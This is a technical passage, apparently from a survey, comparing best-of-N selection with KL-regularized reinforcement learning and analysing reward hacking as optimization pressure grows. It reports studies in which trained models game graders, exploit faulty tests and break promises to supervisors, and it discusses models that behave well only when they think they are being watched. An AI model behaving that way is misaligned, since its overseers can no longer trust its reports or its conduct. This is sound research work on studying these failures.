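*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, when all scores differ, the two policies match exactly only if the raw score is a positive multiple of log F plus a constant. Scores of this form are concentrated just below a maximum and become exponentially rarer further down. There is no particular reason to expect a reward model to produce this shape. Even then, the match is exact only for continuous distributions. With d equally likely answers and a score of this form, the KL divergence between the two policies shrinks roughly as 1/d², so it soon becomes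 negligible as d grows.

### Long answers and many samples

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that needs no special score distribution but assumes a very simple language model. The model draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution, and an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The number of candidates grows with the length of the answer, N = exp(mδ), where δ is a KL budget per token. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted distribution with the same KL budget goes to zero as m grows.

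In this model, the reward depends only on how often each token appears. The reference policy produces an answer with the token frequencies of the tilted distribution with probability roughly exp(−mδ), so exp(mδ) candidates should include about one such answer and few that score much higher. Best-of-N therefore gets almost the same reward per token as the optimum, at no greater KL distance from the reference policy. A policy's shortfall equals β times its distance from π_β, and by much the same reasoning, a policy that does this must be close to the optimum.

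The theorem is weaker than the phrase "asymptotically equivalent" suggests. It shows only that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by the answer length m, goes to zero, so the total divergence may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than m. The required N is also very large, at about 22,000 candidates for a 200-token answer with a budget of 0.05 nats per token.

In a small example from the same paper, a model writes two tokens, each of which is the best token with probability 0.2. Tilting leaves the two tokens independent, but best-of-2 does not. Under best-of-2, the best token appears at any given position 33.4% of the time, so independence would put it in both positions 11.2% of the time. It appears in both only 7.8% of the time, because an answer with just one best token often wins.

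Yang and colleagues also ran numerical tests that did not assume long answers. They generated random reference distributions and rewards over a fixed set of possible outputs. With more than 1,000 outputs, the KL divergence between best-of-N and the optimum was at most 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, they report only that it stayed below 0.5. These tests suggest that best-of-N is closer to the optimum when there are many possible outputs, although random distributions may not resemble those of a language model.

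In real text, each token depends on the tokens before it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to Markov chains, in which each token's probabilities depend on a limited stretch of preceding text. The same result holds, again divided by length and with N growing exponentially. The reward must still be a sum of local terms. A penalty for repeated words can be written this way, but a reward model's score for a whole letter generally cannot. For example, no sum over neighboring words captures what is wrong with a letter that politely asks for a repair and then threatens the landlord's family.

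### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

Small changes to the selection step bring it closer to the tilted distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the strict choice of the top scorer with a weighted lottery. The system draws n candidates and returns candidate i with probability

exp( r(x, y_i)/β ) / Σ_j exp( r(x, y_j)/β ).

With a very small β, the method almost always selects the highest-scoring candidate, so it becomes best-of-N. With a very large β, it selects among the candidates almost uniformly, which gives back the reference policy. If β stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution approaches π_β, whereas ordinary best-of-N moves closer to the top-scoring answer as N grows.

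The paper bounds the remaining error by

D_KL( π_β ‖ π_soft ) ≤ log( 1 + C²/n ),

where C is the standard deviation of exp(r/β) under the reference policy divided by its mean. The error therefore falls at least as fast as 1/n, and the paper proves that no faster rate holds in general. For uniform scores and β = 0.208, C² is about 1.44, so 144 candidates guarantee an error below 0.01 nats. A more general bound for scores between 0 and 1, sinh²(1/(2β))/n, shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. At β = 0.05 it exceeds 100 million divided by n. Soft best-of-N does have one advantage over rejection sampling, which is that it never needs to know the highest possible score.

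Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, randomize the number of candidates instead. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with the result. (The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent random events, such as calls to a plumber in an hour.) Averaging the multiplier N u^(N−1) over this random N gives

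(1 + μu) · exp( μ(u − 1) ),

where u is the score quantile. The exponential factor is the same as in a distribution tilted by u, and only the factor 1 + μu separates the two. For uniform scores, Khalaf and colleagues found numerically that Best-of-Poisson is never more than 0.007 nats further from the reference policy than the tilted distribution with the same average score.

The three methods can be compared at an average score of 0.80, again with uniform scores.

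| Method | Average samples per answer | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.636 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3.67 | 4.67 | 0.6175 |
| Rejection sampling from π_β | 4.84 | 0.6169 |

Best-of-Poisson removes nearly all of the excess distance of best-of-4, but it needs 17% more samples. Best-of-4 still reaches this average with the fewest samples. Other considerations, such as how easily one can tune each method against reward hacking, may matter more than a difference of 0.02 nats.

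Khalaf and colleagues describe Best-of-Poisson as an inference-time approximation to reinforcement learning from human feedback that avoids fine-tuning a new model for every β. This is true if the scores are already uniform. Best-of-Poisson uses only ranks, as best-of-N does, so it approximates the optimum for the score's quantile, not for an arbitrary raw score. Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming uniform scores loses little generality because scores can always be converted to quantiles, but that conversion changes the reward.

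### Reward sizes

Using ranks instead of raw scores can make a large difference when there are few possible answers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three answers, with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The middle answer is only slightly better than the worst. In this example, Best-of-N is visibly worse than the optimal trade-off until N is near 50.

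At N = 4, the average score is 0.239.

| Answer | Score | Reference policy | Best-of-4 | Tilted distribution with the same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.016 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Middle | 0.164 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Best | 0.820 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Best-of-4 moves much of the probability to the middle answer, because the middle answer beats the worst one in every comparison. The tilted distribution barely changes the middle answer's probability and concentrates on the answer that is much better. It reaches the same average with a KL divergence of 0.21 nats, compared with 0.42 for best-of-4.

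With a pass/fail verifier, best-of-N and KL-regularized reinforcement learning both multiply the probability of every passing answer by one factor and that of every failing answer by another. For any single prompt and any N, some KL penalty weight β therefore makes the two policies identical, so having few score levels is not enough to cause a mismatch. But the required β varies with the prompt. If passing scores 1 and failing scores 0, best-of-4 corresponds to β = 0.37 when half the model's answers pass and to β = 0.68 when only 5% do.

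### Dividing the KL budget among prompts

Developers usually use one β for all prompts in KL-regularized reinforcement learning, and one N for all prompts in best-of-N. Without ties, a fixed N gives the same KL divergence from the reference policy on every prompt. A fixed β moves the policy further on prompts where the scores are more spread out. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the divergence is σ²/(2β²), so tripling σ makes it nine times as large.

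Suppose half of all prompts are simple questions whose answers have scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other half are requests for letters, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. With β = 0.5, the tilted distribution has a KL divergence from the base model of 0.08 nats on each question and 2.0 nats on each letter. The average score rises by 1.04 points at an average divergence of 1.04 nats. Best-of-7 has a divergence of 1.09 nats on every prompt and gains 0.27 points on questions and 1.35 on letters, an average of 0.81. Its average gain is smaller because it diverges as much on questions, where little improvement is possible, as it does on letters.

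Dividing KL unevenly across prompts is better only if a reward point means the same thing on every prompt. Training on comparisons ties score differences to the log odds of human preference, which gives the scale some meaning across prompts. But if a reward model is overconfident about letters, a global β will move the policy furthest on letters for that reason alone. The inflated differences don't affect best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the responses. An even division also suits a developer who wants the highest win rate. Without ties, reward quantiles have the same distribution on every prompt, so the optimal policy that Gui and colleagues derive has the same KL on each.

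## What changing the weights adds to selection

Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps and may never reach the tilted distribution, whereas best-of-N samples from π_N exactly.

### Why training can miss the optimum

The derivation of the tilted distribution treats each prompt separately and lets the policy take any shape. But a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes firm letters to landlords more likely may also change, for better or worse, how the model writes to doctors or teachers, even if nobody scored those prompts. Selection affects only the prompts for which the system draws and scores candidates.

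The weights also limit which distributions a model can represent. To match the tilted distribution, a model's choice of first word would have to reflect the scores of all possible continuations. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that a network with a fixed amount of computation is unlikely to learn to compare many candidates internally, because a more direct rule would use that computation better. This is a general argument about efficiency, and the essay allows exceptions, such as randomized mazes that offer no shortcuts. If the argument holds, a trained model gets high scores by applying learned rules rather than by comparing candidates. After training, it needs only one draw per answer, while best-of-64 needs 64.

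During training, the model also learns only from the answers it happens to sample. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on millions of puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. They then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. They used no KL penalty, so the optimal policy always switches to the hammer after two failures with the key.

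When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the original games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did, and training cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. If no attempt in a group wins with the hammer, training doesn't push the model toward it but keeps rewarding the key. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned the switch.

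The same experiment shows that a change in shared weights can affect behavior that was never sampled. The researchers tested nine rules, each with its own obstacle and tools, and in most runs the model learned to switch to the alternative tool on all nine or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Best-of-N could not have done this, because it can only return one of the candidates.

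### The filtering debate

In December 2022, Buck Shlegeris published *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* on the Alignment Forum. Shlegeris thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was no more dangerous than other ways to make a model useful, such as generating 100 outputs and letting a second model pick the best.

David Dalrymple (davidad) disagreed in the comments. Human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". A model trained to predict human text keeps some of the correlation in that text between looking well reasoned and being coherent and accurate. Reinforcement learning, Dalrymple argued, pushes the model to break this correlation by raising its ratings without becoming more coherent or accurate. Filtering finished outputs keeps the correlation, so an output that passes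 is more likely to have the quality the raters thought they were selecting for.

Davidad calls this problem causal Goodhart. It arises when a proxy correlates with a goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy directly has no effect on the goal. Suppose letters that cite the housing code tend to be accurate because people who look up the code also check their facts. Then choosing the letter with the most citations tends to yield an accurate one. But teaching a model to insert citations may produce letters with many citations and as many errors as before.

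Shlegeris replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to the tilted distribution. The multipliers in the tilted distribution and best-of-N both depend only on the score, so two letters with the same score keep their relative probabilities, and neither policy changes the share of accurate letters at each score. The policies differ only in how often they return each score. Shlegeris concluded that we need further assumptions about how score and true value are related to know which policy does worse at a given level of reward.

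Shlegeris was not fully satisfied with the reply because it depends on the penalty. Davidad had not realized that OpenAI penalized distance from the starting model when it trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, and felt only "slightly better" about the method after learning this. Davidad suspected that a policy trained with gradient descent might collapse onto a few answers before the penalty took effect.

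### A Gaussian example

Erik Jenner, another commenter, gave an example in which the two methods reach the same proxy reward but produce different results. Let X be the proxy reward and Y the true reward of an answer. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are positively correlated. Jenner did not specify a value for the correlation, so the figures below use 0.5.

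| Policy | Average X | Average Y | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 1000 by X | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.91 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.31 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.25 |
| Reference policy with only the mean of X shifted | 3.24 | 0 | 7.00 |

The best of 1000 draws has a proxy reward X of about 3.24 on average. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected true reward Y of any draw is half its X, so selection also raises Y to about 1.6 on average. A change in the model's parameters could instead reach the same average X by adding 3.24 to every draw's X without changing Y.

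The tilted distribution raises Y as much as selection does, which supports Shlegeris's claim about the optimum. Shifting X alone earns the same proxy reward at a KL divergence of 7.00 nats instead of 5.25, so the KL-regularized objective ranks it lower. But if training can change only the mean of X, the best available policy at the same β has an X of 2.43 and a Y of 0. The penalty reduces the shift but cannot raise Y. Jenner did not know which parameter changes RLHF makes in practice, and claimed only that such changes can destroy correlations in a way that filtering cannot.

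### Three submodules

Sam Marks proposed a model, worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, in which training does have limited options. Submodule A tries to be both true and persuasive, B only true, and C only persuasive. Each produces a random number, a, b or c, from its own normal distribution. The model combines them with weights that are at least zero and sum to one:

truth = w_A·a + w_B·b, persuasiveness = w_A·a + w_C·c.

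Raters can measure only persuasiveness. Since A contributes to both scores, more persuasive outputs also tend to be truer. Suppose the three weights are equal, each standard deviation is 1, and the means are 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The average output has a persuasiveness of 1 and a truth score of 0.67. Picking the most persuasive of about 36 outputs raises persuasiveness to 2 and the truth score to 1.17.

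Now suppose reinforcement learning can adjust the weights but not the submodules. C gives the most persuasiveness per unit of weight, so without a KL penalty the optimum puts all the weight on C. Persuasiveness again averages 2, but truth falls to 0. If A had the higher mean, all the weight would go to A, and the outputs would be both persuasive and true. Marks concluded that reinforcement learning amplifies whatever causes high reward, while filtering uses only what correlates with it.

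Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, objected that the mismatch between training and filtering comes from the constraint on the weights. The model cannot raise truth and persuasiveness together, because more weight for one submodule means less for another. Filtering can improve both only because it generates many samples and picks among them. Christiano wrote that with a KL penalty, such a capability limit is the only possible source of the mismatch. Without the penalty, the result depends on the details of gradient descent, though the two methods seem quite similar in practice.

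Marks answered that a model built from three fixed submodules could not represent the tilted distribution, whatever its weights, and doubted that a real network could approximate it well either. But Marks also had little confidence in the example, because it produces no reward hacking under best-of-N, whereas experiments do find some. The example shows that limited expressiveness can break a useful correlation, but not how limited real networks are.

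### Extreme samples

Filtering is vulnerable to what the commenters called extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy may track the goal over the usual range of answers but fail at the extremes. Rohin Shah expected this problem to be worse for filtering than for reinforcement learning. Training can change the mechanism that produces answers so that high scores become ordinary, while filtering keeps the old mechanism and must reach the same scores by sampling more and more extreme outputs.

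In the submodule model, if C had a mean of 5 instead of 2, filtering would need billions of candidates to match the trained model's persuasiveness. Jenner suspected that filtering looks safer partly because nobody filters hard enough to get outputs that raters like as much as a fine-tuned model's. If the answers that look best to raters are simple and false, for example, both methods would fail at high scores. Davidad thought that some of the most highly approved answers would also be among the most useful, so this would rarely matter.

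Charlie Steiner's post *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good* (2022) followed the exchange. Conditioning here means training a model to predict text given its rating and then asking for a high rating. Steiner preferred conditioning for language models because it keeps more variety and can aim for a score that people regularly reach. But it exploits the raters more as the requested score rises, and Steiner attributed this problem to the highest-scoring policies, regardless of how they are found.

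### Does training reach answers that sampling misses?

Researchers have measured part of what training adds by comparing trained models with repeated samples from the models they started from. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. It equals the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect verifier.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, single-sample accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while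 pass@256 fell.

A model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems in their tests. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model solved, at least one sample contained correct reasoning. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly helps the model produce, in fewer samples, answers that a perfect verifier could already pick out of many. It does this only partly, since the trained models' single-sample accuracy stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 under all six algorithms tested. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise reports that the questions models can no longer solve after training outnumber those they newly can.

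Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute much of this loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A typical run samples eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 samples is correct, is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model favors. In their experiments, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average single-sample accuracy on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

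They then trained only on problems for which all eight samples had failed, so the model could learn only by making those wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, though more problems were lost. Part of that gain may be noise, because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that problems with no correct sample contain no successful reasoning to reinforce, so training needs some outside structure before rewards become informative.

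In *What Outcome RL Buys* (October 2026), Shan Yang compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from to see where the gains come from. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy, after subtracting the reverse cases. The rest of the gain came from finishing within the length limit and from being right more often on problems the starting model could already solve. Yang also resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and the result held up for 3.5% of them.

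Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Training had raised a small model's accuracy on 120 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. Sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution did not improve on its ordinary top choices. Sharpening favors answers that were already probable under the model, whether or not they are correct, so this result is not evidence against best-of-N with a verifier.

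Training has a clearer advantage on tasks with many steps. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied agents that act, see the result and act again. The trained agents beat the base models at every number of samples tested, although their individual actions were no better on average. From the same state, the trained model chose the better action 46.8% of the time on a programming task and 42.8% of the time in a simple grid game. Right after an error, it chose the better action 67.3% of the time on the programming task and 65.7% of the time in the grid game.

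On successful runs, the trained model gave the whole transcript a probability about e^228 (roughly 10^99) times as high as the base model did. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by at most N, so no feasible N could make those transcripts as likely. But the ratio exaggerates how hard the tasks are for the base model, because it includes every choice of wording, and the base model could succeed with a different transcript.

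*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that training enables a model to produce long solutions that the base model did not, by making it more reliable at sub-tasks it can already solve. Suppose a task has ten steps. If the base model gets each step right 20% of the time, it completes the task about once in ten million attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. Recovering from errors, as Zhu and colleagues' agents did, similarly raises the chance of completing the whole task.

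Two other results favor training. *AuXSpec* (2026) tested a model that writes formal specifications for programs. Within 256 samples, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and the starting model solved one that the trained model did not, although the gap was still narrowing as the number of samples grew. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a vision-language model failed to solve certain mazes in up to 512 attempts, and its trained version solved about 10% of them. The paper infers that the base model cannot solve these mazes however many samples it draws. That conclusion is too strong, because 512 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6%.

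### Sensitivity to the grader

Pass@k measures which answers a model can reach, but training can also change what its behavior depends on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies this and defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor in deployment. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions.

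The team therefore made the two conflict. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write loops in Python) and OpenAI leaders who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The team then measured how much more often the first copy wrote list comprehensions than the second. They used fine-tuning rather than a prompt, which would have been simpler, because models may disbelieve such claims in a prompt or recognize a test.

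They applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the difference changed comparatively little.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

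| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These figures are not for the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. A separate comparison supports the link with training on rewards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit faulty tests. That model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Kimi K2.5, a second model trained this way, shifted far less. Selection does not change the weights, so it cannot cause a lasting shift like this.

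A best-of-N system that draws its candidates from such a model still inherits the disposition. Suppose each candidate from the late checkpoint breaks the promise with probability 87%, independently of the others. With four candidates, all four break it 57% of the time, so even a scorer that detects every broken promise must return one. With 16 candidates, the figure is 11%. A scorer that rewards task completion makes broken promises more likely if it favors the candidates that break them. If each candidate breaks the promise only 9% of the time and the scorer always prefers one that does, best-of-16 would return a broken promise 78% of the time.

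There may also be no bad answers for the scorer to reject. OpenAI researchers point out that a model that behaves well mainly because it believes someone is monitoring it will behave well only where it holds that belief. All N candidates may then be honest during a test and dishonest elsewhere, and a scorer that reads only the answers cannot distinguish this model from a reliably honest one.

Davidad's case for filtering is also weaker for models that have already been through reinforcement learning. It relied on correlations that a model learns from predicting human text, and filtering can preserve only what reinforcement learning left of them.

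## Reward hacking as the number of samples grows

The link between score and quality that filtering preserves can break down among the highest-scoring answers, which matter more as N grows.

### The winner's curse

Khalaf and colleagues explain reward hacking in best-of-N with the winner's curse. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the value most, and so pays too much. Similarly, a candidate in best-of-N can get the top score because it is good, because the scorer overrates it, or both. With more candidates, the scorer tends to overrate the winner by more.

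Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| N | Average score of the selected answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyze the case where the true reward R and the error ε are normally distributed. They prove that if a sample's score is some amount above its mean, its expected true reward is above its own mean by a fixed fraction of that amount, Var(R)/(Var(R) + Var(ε)). When the two variances are equal, half of the winner's above-average score is error, on average. Because the fraction is positive, more samples always raise the expected true reward in this model, though by less than they raise the score. The winner's curse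 alone therefore makes scores misleading but doesn't make extra samples harmful.

The curse also appears in models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies such models, using a verifier that scores candidate actions for safety and task progress. As N grew, selection increasingly favored candidates whose predicted scores were too high.

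### True reward at each score quantile

Whether extra samples help or harm depends on a single curve. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of the reference policy's answers at score quantile u. The winner's quantile has density N u^(N−1), as derived earlier. Since best-of-N looks only at scores, a winner at quantile u is a typical answer from that quantile, with an average true reward of Q(u). The expected true reward of best-of-N is therefore

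V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui and colleagues use this identity, which they describe as standard, to work out when V(N) can fall. They start with the effect of one more sample. The new sample changes the result only if it outscores the current best. For any quantile u, the current best lies below u with probability u^N, and the new sample lies above u with probability 1 − u. If Q is smooth with slope Q′, the change in true reward is

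V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) Q′(u) du.

The weight u^N (1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), which is 0.985 for N = 64. The sixty-fifth sample therefore helps if higher-scoring answers tend to be better around the top few percent of the ranking, and hurts if they tend to be worse. How well the scorer ranks mediocre answers has little effect at this N.

If Q never falls, no term in the integral is negative, so V(N) never falls either. As N grows, V(N) approaches the value of Q at the very top of the ranking. If Q levels off near the top, further samples eventually add almost nothing.

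Suppose Q rises up to some quantile u* and falls beyond it. Dividing the integral by u*^N does not change its sign, but it makes the positive contributions from below u* shrink as N grows, because (u/u*)^N shrinks there, while the negative contributions from above u* grow. So once an extra sample stops helping, no later sample helps, and V(N) has a single peak. The peak can be at N = 1, in which case any selection does harm.

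In the example of the tenant's letter, the true reward is the chance of getting the boiler repaired. Suppose letters in the bottom half of the ranking succeed 20% of the time and those between the 50th and 98th percentiles succeed 60% of the time. The top 2% are full of elaborate legal threats, which raise the reward model's score but anger landlords, and these letters succeed 10% of the time. The identity then gives V(N) = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.98^N − 0.4 × 0.5^N.

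| N | Chance of a repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 16 | 46% |
| 64 | 24% |
| 1000 | 10% |

Best-of-5 is the best choice for the tenant, who would be better off with a single unselected letter than with one selected from 27 or more candidates. The average reward-model score still keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. Testing the reward model on random pairs of letters would probably miss the problem, because only 4% of such pairs include a letter from the top 2%.

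Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the proxy equal to the true reward, except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made the true reward fall as the proxy score rose. As N increased, the true reward of best-of-N rose and then fell.

### How many turning points?

Khalaf and colleagues also prove a theorem about the shape of the curve for any family of policies with one adjustable parameter, such as N, under three conditions.

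1. Raising the parameter moves probability toward higher scores, in the sense that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with the score. For best-of-N, going from N₁ to N₂ gives the ratio (N₂/N₁) u^(N₂−N₁), which does.
2. The derivative of the log density with respect to the parameter is continuous and rises with the score. For best-of-N it is 1/N + log u.
3. The true reward is bounded and not negative.

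The theorem shows that, as the number of samples grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Only a rise followed by a fall is reward hacking in the paper's sense.

The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is misleading. Steady improvement is one of the four possible shapes, so an imperfect proxy may never cause a decline. The theorem establishes only that the curve changes direction at most once.

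Even this is too strong for an arbitrary bounded reward. Let Q be 0 below the median, 1 between quantiles 0.5 and 0.9, 0 between 0.9 and 0.99, and 1 above that. All three conditions hold, but

V(N) = 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.99^N

rises to 0.63 at N = 3, falls to 0.29 at N = 25, and then climbs toward 1. The proof relies on a result about how many times the average of a fixed function can change sign, but the function in the proof changes with N.

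Gui and colleagues prove a version that avoids this problem: V(N) has no more turning points than Q, so if Q has one, V(N) has at most one. They note that averaging over prompts can add turning points to Q, for instance when easy prompts peak early and hard ones late. A developer who sees performance fall between N = 4 and N = 16 cannot be certain that it will keep falling, though it would be unusual for a scorer to misrank samples and then rank them correctly again at higher scores.

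### Early measurements with a gold reward model

Measuring V(N) requires the true reward of a very large number of answers, and human judgments are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the gold model labeled the one it scored higher as better. The team trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

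In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL. If the peak came at 3 nats, or about 54 samples, the whole gain would be gone at 12 nats, or about 440,000 samples. The reinforcement learning curve is less symmetrical and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak.

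The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. They had less confidence in the reinforcement learning formula near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so the harm from heavy optimization decreased smoothly with their size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but four times as many comparisons did. The size of the policy, the model writing the answers, had less effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

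The paper attributes part of that gap to noise, through an effect like the winner's curse. It attributes most of the eventual decline to extremal Goodhart, as the selected answers become less like those in the proxy's training data.

One question from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a 12-million-parameter proxy, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90, up from 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34, down from 0.48). The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Averages over many questions follow a much smoother trend, but the pothole's score illustrates that the gold model can differ from a human judge. These experiments cannot detect a mistake that the proxy and the gold model share.

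### Why KL is a poor common scale

The comparison between selection and training depends on what one holds equal. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-N both to raise the gold score and to start lowering it, so comparing them only at equal KL could make training seem less prone to reward hacking.

At equal proxy reward, reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked much more alike. Early on, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-N's gold score. Later it peaked at a higher gold score. The early result fits Dalrymple's argument that filtering preserves more of the useful correlation between score and quality, but the later one does not. These runs also had no KL penalty, which was the condition that worried Dalrymple most. The evidence comes mainly from one set of prompts and one training algorithm,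 PPO, with mostly default settings, so it does not show that either method is safer in general.

KL is misleading here because it measures how much the probabilities change, whether or not the change affects the reward. Suppose the reference policy opens one letter in 150 with "Good day", and a new policy always does. If the letters are otherwise the same, the new policy is 5 nats from the old one, about as far as best-of-400, but its letters are no more likely to get the boiler repaired. Gao and colleagues point out that a targeted change can also have a large effect on behavior while adding little KL.

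Little of best-of-N's KL comes from changes unrelated to the score. Gradient training can make such changes, and each step starts from the policy the last step produced. Without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while best-of-N's grows only as log N.

The matching peaks of the two policy sizes suggest that KL is still useful for comparing runs of the same method. But in these experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score that training reached at a given KL without raising the gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. This result may be sensitive to the training settings, according to the paper.

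### The amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but could not describe its effect with a formula as clean as the one for model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) ),

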